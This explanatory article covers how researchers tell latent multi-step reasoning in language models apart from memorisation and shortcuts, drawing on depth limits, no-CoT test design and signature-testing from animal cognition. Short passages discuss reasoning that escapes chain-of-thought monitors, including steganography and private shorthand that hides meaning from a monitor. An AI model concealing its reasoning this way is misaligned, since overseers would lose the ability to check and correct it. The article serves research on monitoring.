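# Behavioural signatures of latent multi-step reasoning in language models

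## What is latent multi-step reasoning?

In latent multi-step reasoning, a language model combines two or more facts or operations internally, without writing out any intermediate step. A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. These systems usually write out some reasoning before answering a hard question, but they can also answer at once, and they are sometimes right even when the question takes several steps. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked through the steps internally, repeated an answer from its training text, or relied on a surface cue that happened to lead to the right answer. One way to distinguish these explanations is to look for behavioural signatures, which are patterns in answers and errors that we would expect under one explanation but not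 the others.

Latent multi-step reasoning matters both for correcting what models know and for safety. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) that if a model combines facts as it answers, correcting one stored fact should also correct the conclusions that depend on it. A model that stores each conclusion separately will keep giving the old ones. For safety, developers often use one AI system to read another's reasoning text and catch problems early, as the UK's AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), but the monitoring system cannot see steps that are never written out.

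### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Sebastian Raschka explains, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

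The layers run in a fixed order, which limits how many dependent steps a network can perform before it must produce a token. A step that needs the result of an earlier one has to happen in a higher layer. If every such step takes at least *k* layers, a network with *L* layers has room for at most *L*/*k* of them. For example, a 44-layer network has room for four steps that take 11 layers each. Real steps may take different numbers of layers, so the formula only illustrates the limit. The limit also applies only to steps that depend on each other, because a network can look up several unrelated facts in parallel in the same layers.

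A model can get around the limit by writing a chain of thought (CoT), which is intermediate reasoning written as text before the answer. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so that pass can use the earlier result and still has every layer available for further calculation. After *n* written tokens, the longest possible sequence of dependent calculations is about (*n* + 1) × *L* layers instead of *L*.

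Extra tokens help much less when the model did not write them itself. Testers sometimes put filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. These give the network more positions at which to compute, but they don't lengthen the path from the bottom layer to the top. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, acknowledges that filler cannot fundamentally remove this bottleneck, but found that it improved recent models' scores on mathematics problems that look quite sequential.

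Some models increase their depth by running each token through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that Raschka uses as an example, has 22 layers and sends every token through them twice, which gives 44 layers of sequential computation. Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar method, known as recurrent depth or looping. OpenAI did not confirm it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. So even if Astra does loop, its depth is still limited, and the limit is not dramatically higher than GPT-4's.

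However, models can perform well below their ceiling, and by different amounts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some architectural changes and as a model gets better at predicting text. Rohan Subramani, who tested Astra in September 2026, suspects that looping helps more than one would expect from the number of layers. If a fact is stored in the early layers but needed late in the pass, the network is already beyond those layers, and looping gives it another chance to retrieve the fact. The vectors sent around the loop can also carry far more information than a single written token. He is guessing from Astra's performance on a couple of dozen prompts, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the network to check.

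### Two hops from Tesla to radon

Answering the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. Each step is called a hop, which is a single act of recall or inference whose result the next step needs. The result of an earlier hop is called an intermediate answer. Here it is 86, which the question never states.

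In the notation that Yang and colleagues use, each hop is a function. Write *r*₁ for "age at death" and *r*₂ for "element with this atomic number", and the question becomes

*r*₂(*r*₁(Tesla)) = *r*₂(86) = radon.

As the brackets show, the order matters because a model can't look up element 86 until it has produced the number 86. In a chain of thought, the model writes the number down ("Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon"). If it must answer immediately, it has to form the 86, or something that does the same job, partway through its layers and use it in the remaining ones.

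Many papers call the intermediate answer a bridge entity because it joins two facts. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

A model may answer a question in fewer hops than the wording suggests. Someone could work out who "the 17th US president" was by going down a list, but the phrase appears next to the name Andrew Johnson so often that a model may treat it almost as another name for him. If so, a model asked what day the 17th president was born would perhaps need only one hop to answer a question that is written as two.

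Where the facts come from also matters. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) explains that older research on multi-hop questions was mostly open-book, meaning it gave the model a set of documents and asked it to connect them. The Tesla question is closed-book, so the model has to recall both facts from training. Other tests supply the facts in the prompt but still don't let the model write out its reasoning, which removes the difficulty of recalling the facts while keeping the difficulty of chaining them.

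### Four ways to get the right answer

A model that immediately replies "radon" may have remembered the answer to the whole question. Somebody may have remarked online that Tesla's age at death is radon's atomic number, or the question may have leaked from a published test into the training text. The model would then be recalling a single fact instead of chaining several together. This does happen with well-known tests. Greenblatt found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could correctly answer 80 to 90% of the problems from several popular mathematics collections without writing out any reasoning, and that it did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones. Memory is the most likely explanation, because a model that was working out the answers would normally do worse on the hard problems.

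The model may instead have used a shortcut, a cue that yields the right answer without the intended steps. Yang and colleagues count a model as able to exploit a shortcut when it can answer correctly from only part of the question. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended steps are to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games. But Johansson's name and "United States" often appear together on the web, so the name alone may be enough. The words "the country of" may also be enough, since "the United States" commonly follows them. Yang and colleagues judged 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset to be open to shortcuts. Test designers can limit the success of blind guessing by choosing question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would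 score below 5%, but a link between a particular name and a particular answer is harder to spot.

Comparison questions allow another shortcut. To answer whether radon or gold has the higher atomic number, a model might recall 86 and 79 and compare them. It might instead use a stored order, a ranking learned in training that it can read off without recalling exact values. Periodic tables and textbooks contain plenty of material for learning one. A stored order is more flexible than a remembered question because it also covers pairs that never appeared together in the training text, and it is more reliable than most shortcuts because it tracks the quantity in question. But a model that uses it does not recall the two numbers or compare them. This shortcut doesn't apply to the Tesla question, which involves no comparison.

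What remains is composition: the model recalls 86, uses it to find radon, and does both while answering. This is latent multi-step reasoning in the full sense. Nothing forces a model to use the same route every time, and a score on a test may well mix all of them. Owain Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned or remembered. The usual remedy is to pick questions that nobody is likely to have written down before, such as who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. (Camilo José Cela did, in 1989.)

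### How testers keep a model from writing

All of this assumes that the model answered immediately, without writing out any reasoning. In a no-CoT test, the model must answer this way, and such tests now take more care to set up than they once did.

A model that seems to answer "radon" immediately may have first written several hundred tokens of reasoning. Current models write their reasoning in ordinary text, but special markers set it apart and software sends it to a separate stream, as Armin Ronacher described in August 2026. The companies behind closed models probably show users only a summary of it.

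So testers switch reasoning off where the provider allows it, then prompt the model to answer first. Greenblatt's instructions for mathematics problems end "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." Ten solved examples come before the problem, each showing only the answer. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also wrote the start of the reply, "Answer:", so that the next token had to begin the answer. Short answers work best because each extra token brings another forward pass, which gives the model a little more computation. Yang and colleagues also exclude replies that state the intermediate answer before the final one, such as "1984, so the United States", because they contain written reasoning, however brief.

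The next check is for reasoning in the hidden stream. Subramani told Astra to give its final answer "on your very first token" and looked at the count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's interface returns with each reply. It was zero for all 540 samples. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) tested the same model on a much larger set of tasks, using a prompt that put it into a "recall mode" and setting its reasoning effort to low. The count mattered more here because the low setting does not turn reasoning off, and it was again zero across about 71,000 samples. The count comes from OpenAI, which sells the model, but Subramani also notes that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong. A model that was secretly writing out its steps would probably have done better.

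Some providers offer no way to disable reasoning, as with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. To test Gemini without reasoning, a tester can write the start of its reply, cap the reply at 20 tokens, and mark any reply that contains reasoning as wrong. The resulting score may be too low, because the unusual format may hurt performance and the model might have answered correctly without the reasoning that got a reply rejected. The score will be too high if the service that relays the replies sometimes removes the reasoning, because a worked solution will then look like an immediate answer. In one set of tests, scores stayed near chance on four-hop questions, where undetected written reasoning should have produced some surprising successes, and raising the length cap changed little. This makes it unlikely, though still possible, that such reasoning raised the scores much. On one question, Gemini wrote out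 reasoning every time it was sampled without randomness, so the tester could get a measurement only by adding some randomness and resampling until a reply contained no reasoning.

### Coded reasoning and out-of-context reasoning

Latent reasoning is easy to confuse with written reasoning that misleads. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* defines terms to distinguish them, because safety researchers kept misunderstanding each other. Reasoning is encoded when the text carries a meaning that a monitor cannot read. The model might hide a message inside harmless-looking sentences, which is steganography, or drift into a private shorthand. A model may also write a clear justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. All of these need text, unlike latent reasoning. Encoded reasoning can continue for as long as the text does, because each token goes back through all the model's layers,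 whereas latent steps have to fit within those layers.

Latent reasoning does not require steganography, because a model can leave steps unwritten instead of encoding them in its text. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the company had seen no evidence of steganography. Steganography is hardly a concern in a no-CoT test, because there is no reasoning text in which to hide a code.

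Out-of-context reasoning is a wider term than latent multi-step reasoning. Evans defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text available to the model. The immediate answers about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize and about Tesla both qualify, but the definition also covers inference during training. For example, a model might train on thousands of separate statements, each giving the distance from an unnamed city to a known one, and afterwards be able to name the city, even though no single statement contained the answer. The model may have identified the city while learning to fit the data, in which case it only recalls the answer when asked. Latent multi-step reasoning, as the term is used here, covers only the steps that take place between the question and the answer.

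## Why look at errors and not only at correct answers?

The answer "radon" to the Tesla question looks the same whether a model composed it, remembered it or reached it through a shortcut. Psychologists who study animals have faced the same difficulty. In the 1900s a horse called Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems because its owner was unconsciously giving it cues to the right answers (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*).

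In some cases, success alone doesn't show whether an animal had an insight or combined behaviours it had already learned. Scarf and Colombo (2020), in *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, retell the story of a chimpanzee that couldn't reach a hanging banana. It stood still in front of a wooden box, then suddenly tipped the box towards the banana, climbed up and tore the fruit down, which looked like insight. Decades later, Robert Epstein and colleagues rewarded pigeons for pushing a small box towards a target, and for climbing on a box to reach a toy banana. When they then put the box in one corner and the banana in another, a pigeon paced about for a while, pushed the box under the banana, climbed on and pecked it. The pigeon had learned both behaviours in training, and perhaps the chimpanzee had learned them somewhere too.

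Several possible processes can generate any one behaviour, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They think researchers have relied too much on success-testing, which measures whether an animal or machine can solve a problem. They propose signature-testing, which focuses on errors, biases and other patterns in how the animal or machine processes information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* summarises their definition of a signature as any pattern of evidence that narrows the range of possible explanations. The more a signature narrows that range, the more diagnostic it is. An explanation still has to account for correct answers as well as errors.

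### Pigeons and monkeys on the same number test

Scarf and Colombo used this approach to compare two experiments on number. In one, two rhesus monkeys learned to put pictures in order by how many shapes each contained, from one to four. The shapes varied in size, colour and form, so the monkeys couldn't go by how much of the picture was filled. In the other, four pigeons learned the same task with one to three shapes. The experimenters then tested both species on pairs of larger numbers that had never appeared in training. The monkeys ordered 74% of these pairs correctly and the pigeons 73.6%.

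Counting correct answers would show only this near-tie, but the two species might have reached it in different ways. So Scarf and Colombo also looked at which pairs caused trouble. Both species did better and responded faster when the numbers were further apart, a pattern called the distance effect. Both also did worse as the ratio of the smaller number to the larger rose. For example, one versus two and eight versus nine both differ by one, but the smaller number is 50% of the larger in the first pair and 89% in the second. People show the same two patterns.

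Scarf and Colombo conclude that there is no qualitative difference between pigeons and primates on these tasks. The matching errors make a shared process more likely than the matching scores alone would, but two patterns in six animals are weak evidence for such a general claim. The pigeons did learn more slowly, needing well over a year for lists of three, while the monkeys learned harder four-picture lists in months.

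### What one answer is worth as evidence

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much an answer should change anyone's mind. Suppose the only two explanations are composition and a shortcut. Then

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | composition) / P(answer | shortcut),

where P(answer | composition) is the probability of that answer if the model composes. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the answer is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

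Suppose a model that works by composition would answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model that uses a shortcut would do so 80% of the time. A correct answer then favours composition by a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, which should raise someone's confidence in composition from 50% to about 53%. Correct answers are usually weak evidence like this, because people only propose explanations for a model's success that would produce correct answers most of the time.

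A specific mistake can be much more informative than a correct answer. Suppose a model, when asked directly, wrongly gives Tesla's age at death as 87. If it composes, it should often carry the error forward and name element 87, francium. A model that simply associates Tesla with radon has no particular reason to name francium. If the first kind of model names francium 60% of the time and the second 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.02 = 30, which raises someone's confidence that the model composes from 50% to about 97%. It would take 29 correct answers in a row to have the same effect.

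| Answer | If the model composes | If it uses a shortcut | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on an ordinary question | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Wrong, on an ordinary question | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Francium, from a model that puts Tesla's death at 87 | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Anything else from that model | 40% | 98% | 0.41 |

This comparison flatters the francium test a little, because the model will often answer something else, and that counts against composition. A fairer measure averages the logarithm of the ratio over all possible outcomes. For a model that really does compose, an ordinary question scored right or wrong gives

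0.9 ln(1.125) + 0.1 ln(0.5) ≈ 0.037,

while the francium question gives

0.6 ln(30) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.98) ≈ 1.68.

On average, then, one francium question is worth about 46 ordinary ones.

The advantage depends on the rival explanation. *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, a critique of how experimental psychologists use information theory, points out that data carry information only relative to the two hypotheses under comparison. If one of the hypotheses changes, the same francium answer may be very weak evidence. For example, a model might have imperfectly memorised the answer radon and slip to its neighbour in the periodic table. If such a model output francium 40% of the time, the ratio would be only 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A tester could avoid this problem by using a case where the model's error about the age is larger. If a model has stored someone's age at death as 58 instead of 79,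 it should answer cerium instead of gold if it composes, and those two elements are far apart in the table.

### What makes a good signature

Finding a pattern that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under its rivals takes some care.

The tester should predict the pattern before looking at the data. Suppose a tester searches the results for any of 50 patterns that might suggest composition, each of which has a 2% chance of appearing by accident if the model uses a shortcut. If the patterns are independent, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Even if composition were certain to produce at least one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Explanations are also easy to adjust after seeing the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a complaint that researchers can construct an explanation based on learned associations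 "post-hoc for every experimental outcome". One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their methods and planned analysis before they collect the data.

Researchers also have to consider more than the most obvious rival explanation. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* illustrates the problem with an experiment by Amanda Seed and colleagues on rooks, birds of the crow family. The rooks had to get food out of a transparent tube without dropping it into a trap. Seven of the eight learned to do this and then solved a second version. But a simple rule, avoiding the hole with a black disc at the bottom, would have worked for both. So Seed and colleagues built two more tubes that no single visual rule could solve, and only one rook succeeded with both.

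Guillem may have understood how the traps worked, but the paper argues that a more powerful form of associative learning could also explain the result, because a rook spends much of its life handling objects and learning that they fall when nothing supports them. Taylor and colleagues use the term "not-A-then-B error" for ruling out one explanation and jumping to a favourite, forgetting that others remain. Testers of language models can easily make the same mistake. If nobody has ever written a question down, a model can't have memorised the whole question, but it could still use a shortcut to answer it. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, recommend working out what each explanation predicts and then designing tasks on which the predictions differ.

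General difficulty is a particularly common rival explanation. Almost any process makes more mistakes on harder questions, so a fall in accuracy is weak evidence of which process is at work unless the tester can rule out other things that make the questions hard. Bastos and Taylor describe a test of self-control in which birds watched a human hand move food from one hiding place to another. New Caledonian crows did poorly at first because they had trouble following the hands, and after practice at this they performed about as well as great apes.

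Bastos and Taylor suggest giving every animal a simple baseline task first, to check that it can handle the set-up. The equivalent for a language model is to ask for Tesla's age at death and for element 86 separately. If the model gets both right and the combined question wrong, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. The test method can matter too, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that models perform differently when asked whether a sentence is grammatical than when testers look directly at the probabilities the models assign to sentences.

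Finally, establishing a signature takes many different questions. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% on one kind of question to 75% on another, the gap could easily be due to chance. For a drop of that size to be twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), a tester needs roughly 550 questions of each kind. The questions need to differ because asking about Tesla 550 times measures precisely how the model handles Tesla, but may reveal nothing about how it handles anyone else. Similarly, the likelihood ratios of two francium-style errors multiply to 900 only if the errors are independent.

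Different kinds of evidence also help, since a rival explanation that predicts one pattern may not predict the next. Kea, a species of New Zealand parrot, can choose between two jars of mixed tokens by comparing the proportions of rewarding ones. Capuchin monkeys seem to use a cruder rule in the same situation: they avoid the jar with the most unrewarding objects. Bastos and Taylor report that kea also adjusted their choices when a barrier blocked off part of each jar, and when they had seen that the person drawing the tokens preferred the rewarding kind. A rule about counting unrewarding tokens would not explain all of these choices.

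### Error patterns can have several causes too

A language model may make the same kind of error as a person for a different reason. Models have tended to struggle with sums involving large numbers, as many people do. But Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain that the models' difficulty often comes from how numbers are split into tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while the software cuts a longer number into pieces that don't line up with its digits. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

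*CogBattery* (2026) found similar mismatches when it gave text versions of 13 psychology experiments to 54 models. One was the n-back task, in which a person watches a sequence and reports whenever an item matches the one a set number of places earlier. Lures, which match an item at the wrong distance, tend to fool people. They affected the models too, but the models also reported matches for ordinary, non-lure items at a rate 25.7 percentage points above the human rate. A researcher who checked only whether lures caused extra errors would have missed this. Telling composition from a shortcut means comparing two explanations of the model, which doesn't require showing that the model thinks like a person. Human errors can at most suggest what to look for.

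A more serious objection is that signatures also have the many-to-one problem. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe a study of birds that hide food and remember what they put where, and when. The researchers built two computer models of the bird. In one, it mentally replays past events, and in the other, it only links places and times with states such as hunger. Both models matched the behaviour of real birds in the laboratory. Sepehr Razavi doubts that signature-testing can overcome the stronger version of the problem. In the terms used above, if two explanations give every possible answer the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and no number of questions will distinguish them.

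In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi also questions how original the approach is. He argues that some of the better studies of whether apes understand other minds were already narrowing down the explanations in this way, and that other researchers may be well aware of the problems Taylor and colleagues describe. That seems fair, though his complaint is more about credit than about the method. He also calls the approach "yet to be implemented", which is harder to accept because Scarf and Colombo had explicitly used it on pigeons in 2020.

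Supporters of the approach have practical replies to the many-to-one problem. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina recommend turning each explanation into a working computer model, because a model makes precise predictions where a verbal description is vague. If two models fit every existing experiment, researchers can look for a new experiment for which the models make different predictions. In one study, researchers gave learning algorithms the same puzzle-box states and actions that a cockatoo had gone through, then compared how each algorithm learned with how the bird did. Halina endorses signature-testing in her book on animal minds, but argues that the field should also draw more on neuroscience and biology. The counterpart for language models is to measure what happens inside the network, which outside researchers can do only when a developer releases the model's weights.

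## Why would accuracy fall as two compared values get closer?

Educated adults almost never make a mistake when saying which of two digits is larger, but they take slightly longer to choose between 8 and 9 than between 2 and 9. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how people make these judgements. People might have memorised which digit is larger in every pair. They might do a quick calculation, such as counting the steps from one digit to the other. Or they might compare numbers much as they compare the lengths of two lines, where a small difference is harder to see than a large one.

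Response times support the analogy between comparing numbers and comparing lines. People take longer to compare close numbers, such as 8 and 9, than distant ones. If they looked up memorised answers, there would be no obvious reason for this difference, and if they counted the steps between the numbers, distant pairs should take longer. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports that people also make more mistakes on close pairs, and adds that memorising answers would be inefficient because the number of possible pairs is unlimited.

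Like Scarf and Colombo's monkeys and pigeons, people also do better when the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one is higher (the ratio effect). For a given gap, they are faster on small numbers (the size effect). *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual explanation for all these effects, which is that people seem to place numbers on a mental number line by their logarithms, so larger numbers crowd together. On such a line, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 50 and 100.

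### Deriving the curve from noisy values

A language model could show the distance effect for a similar reason if it holds values only roughly. Suppose someone asks a model whether Tesla lived longer than Thomas Edison, without letting it write out any reasoning. Tesla died at 86 and Edison at 84, but suppose the network has only a rough estimate of each age. Write *a* for the higher true age, *b* for the lower one and *d* for the gap between them. The two estimates are

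*x*ₐ = *a* + *e*ₐ and *x*_b = *b* + *e*_b,

where the errors *e*ₐ and *e*_b are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The model answers correctly if *x*ₐ is larger than *x*_b. The variances of independent errors add up, so the difference *x*ₐ − *x*_b has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √(σ² + σ²) = σ√2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

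P(correct) = Φ(*d* / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

If σ is 5 years, the model will be right about 56% of the time when the ages are one year apart, which is little better than chance. This rises to 61% for a gap of two years, as with Tesla and Edison, and 76% for a gap of five. Marie Curie died at 66, 20 years younger than Tesla, and with a gap that large the model should be right 99.8% of the time. The errors in the estimates are the same size at every gap, but they are very unlikely to reverse the order when the ages are 20 years apart.

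Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, uses almost the same formula for people who see two groups of dots and judge which has more. The difference is that the noise applies to logarithms, so accuracy depends on the ratio *r* of the two numbers:

P(correct) = Φ(ln *r* / (*w*√2)).

Here *w* measures how noisy a person's sense of number is, and for adults it is about 0.15 to 0.20. With *w* = 0.17, someone would be right 99.8% of the time when comparing one dot with two, but only 69% of the time when comparing eight with nine. The formula therefore reproduces the size effect, unlike the version with equal noise in years. Dehaene reports that it fitted the judgements of both French people and the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words.

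"Noise" means something slightly different for a language model than for a person. A person's estimate can vary from one attempt to the next, but a network that runs without added randomness always produces the same probabilities for the same prompt. Its errors may still differ between facts or with the wording of the question, so the formula describes a model's accuracy over many different pairs.

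### Exact recall predicts a flat line

Now suppose that a model recalls each age exactly with probability *p* and otherwise recalls nothing. If it has both ages, it compares them correctly, and if it lacks either one, it guesses. The chance of having both is *p*², so

P(correct) = *p*² + (1 − *p*²)/2.

For *p* = 0.9 this is 90.5%. The gap *d* doesn't appear in the formula, so accuracy is the same at every distance. This assumes that comparing two exact numbers is equally easy whatever the gap, which seems reasonable for recent models. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that models always chose the larger of two numbers if both were in the same notation.

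A model that recalls two exact ages and compares them is composing facts, but its accuracy does not fall as the ages get closer. Composition alone therefore does not produce this distance effect, which is evidence of graded information, meaning information that can be roughly right. A model that composes facts will show the effect if its recall is fuzzy, but a model may also show it without composing, for example if it reads the answer from a stored order in which neighbouring items are hard to tell apart.

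Composition also predicts that the accuracy curve flattens when a question involves more facts. For example, to say whether Tesla lived longer than Mozart and John F. Kennedy combined (35 + 46 = 81 years), a model needs three ages, each with its own error. The variance of the difference rises to 3σ², so accuracy becomes Φ(*d* / (σ√3)).

| Gap | Two noisy ages | One noisy age against the sum of two | Exact recall with *p* = 0.9, otherwise guessing |
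|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 55% | 90.5% |
| 5 years | 76% | 72% | 90.5% |
| 20 years | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A tester could estimate σ from simple comparisons and then check whether accuracy on the sums falls by the predicted amount. This is a stricter test than looking for any fall, but the predicted fall is small, about four percentage points at a gap of five years. The tester would need roughly 870 questions of each kind for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. Mistakes in the addition would also flatten the curve, so a larger fall would be hard to interpret.

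### When the model knows only one of the two values

The flat line depends on the model guessing at random whenever it lacks one of the ages, but it could do better by using the age it has. Suppose it has Tesla's age at death, 86, but no information about the other person. Most people die younger than that, so "Tesla" is a good guess. If *F*(*a*) is the share of people in the test who died younger than *a*, the best guess is right with probability *F*(*a*) or 1 − *F*(*a*), whichever is larger. Accuracy then depends on how extreme the known age is. If ages at death in the test are normally distributed around 75 with a standard deviation of 12, accuracy is 82% with only Tesla's age, 53% with only Einstein's (76), and almost 100% with only Mozart's.

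This strategy produces a distance effect by itself. If the typical age of 75 lies between the two people's ages, the guess will be right whichever age the model can recall. If both ages are on the same side of 75, the guess will be right with one of them and wrong with the other. For example, a model that can recall only Edison's age will wrongly pick Edison over Tesla. Distant pairs are more likely to have the typical age between them, so they will be easier on average. With *p* = 0.9, the model can recall exactly one of the ages in 18% of pairs, and its accuracy would rise from 90.5% on the closest pairs towards 99.5% on the most distant ones.

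Accuracy can fall gradually as two ages get closer even if every age the model recalls is exact, because the model may recall only one of them and guess whether the other is higher or lower. One way to check for this is to keep the gap constant and compare pairs that straddle the typical age, such as 73 and 78, with pairs above it, such as 81 and 86. Accuracy should be the same for both kinds of pair if the two estimates are equally noisy, but higher for the straddling pairs if the model is guessing from one known age. A tester can also ask for each age separately beforehand and leave out pairs for which the model knows only one.

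### Using answer probabilities instead of response times

Psychologists usually measure the distance effect in response times, because people make so few mistakes on easy comparisons. This doesn't work for a standard language model, because each forward pass goes through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) point out in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* that a model's response time depends on the prompt's length, not its content.

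Shaki and colleagues used the model's confidence instead. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, they defined this as

confidence = P(right answer) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the right answer is "yes", and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, its confidence in the right answer is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 90%. If the network's computation only slightly favours one answer, the two probabilities should be close together. Confidence can therefore show that one comparison was harder than another even when the model got both right.

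Confidence can also reflect factors unrelated to the comparison, such as a general tendency to say "yes". Shaki and colleagues dealt with this by asking about each pair in both orders, and asking both which was smaller and which was bigger. They also varied the punctuation and the labels for question and answer, since the same prompt would always give the same probabilities. Each pair of animals appeared in 240 versions and each pair of numbers in 120.

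Another problem is that confidence cannot go above 100%. The model in this study, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003, was almost certain when asked directly which of two small numbers was larger, so its confidence could barely rise for easier pairs. The researchers made the task harder by telling the model that *x* was one number and *y* was another, then asking whether *x* was less than *y*. This lowered its confidence enough for differences between pairs to show.

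### The distance effect in language models

GPT-3's confidence rose with the distance between two numbers, or between two animals ranked by size. This distance effect did not appear when GPT-3 was asked which of two letters came first in the alphabet, and it was reversed for months, where GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the effect seems to apply to comparisons of size but not of order.

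Shaki and colleagues considered several explanations for the effect with animals and numbers, including that GPT-3 might have had only a vague idea of how big each animal was, so its estimates for animals of similar size overlapped. They doubt that this is the whole cause, because the effect also appeared for small numbers, which GPT-3 could compare almost perfectly when asked directly. This is a good argument against vague knowledge of what "three" means, but it doesn't rule out noise that arises during the task, since the harder format may have made it more difficult to retrieve the two numbers accurately.

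The effect might also arise because the tokens for similar animals have similar vectors when they enter the network. It remained when the researchers put spaces between the letters of each name, which breaks up the usual tokens. But a network can reassemble a spelled-out word in its early layers, so similar vectors might still have caused the effect in later layers. The researchers also expected neighbouring numbers to be compared with each other more often on the internet than distant ones, so if familiarity were the cause, GPT-3 should have been more confident about the neighbours.

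Shaki and colleagues think GPT-3 has something like a mental number line. The results for months and letters weaken the case for a single line that the model uses for anything with an order. People recite both sequences, so "March, April" is a much more common phrase than "January, September", and this familiarity may have affected those results.

More recent models also show the effect. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested 22 models on five dimensions, including city population. When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, accuracy was higher at a distance of six than at a distance of one in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and dimension. When the prompt supplied the facts, the effect reversed in most of the models.

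### Where graded information might come from

Networks tend to represent numbers of similar size with similar vectors. Shah and colleagues measured this in six early models, including BERT and GPT-2, for the numbers from one to nine. They used similarity as a stand-in for human response time, assuming that numbers with more similar vectors are harder to tell apart. Similarity fell steadily as the distance between the numbers grew, and a straight line accounted for 95% of the variation on average. The size effect was weaker, and was strong only for digits such as "3", not for words such as "three".

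The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because Shah and colleagues averaged all the pairs at each distance before fitting the line, which removed most of the scatter and left only eight points. They also never asked the models to compare anything. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, later took the vectors from sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and sequences, using both the early models and newer ones. The distance and ratio effects held up well across these tasks, but the size effect varied in Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training in mathematics.

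Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tested both the vectors that represent numbers and the models' answers. In three models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the distances between vectors matched differences between the numbers' logarithms much better than differences between the numbers themselves. This may be because of the training text. Small numbers were far more common than large ones among six million whole numbers from web pages, and theories of efficient coding predict that a system with such input will represent small numbers more finely.

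Cacioli then asked the models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated that Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell two numbers apart, which is similar to people, although the confidence interval ran from 4% to 36%. But noise alone does not explain these scores well. With *w* = 0.2, Dehaene's formula predicts about 57% for the closest pairs and nearly 100% for the most distant. Llama did much better than that on the close pairs, perhaps because it sometimes worked out the exact numbers, and worse on the distant ones.

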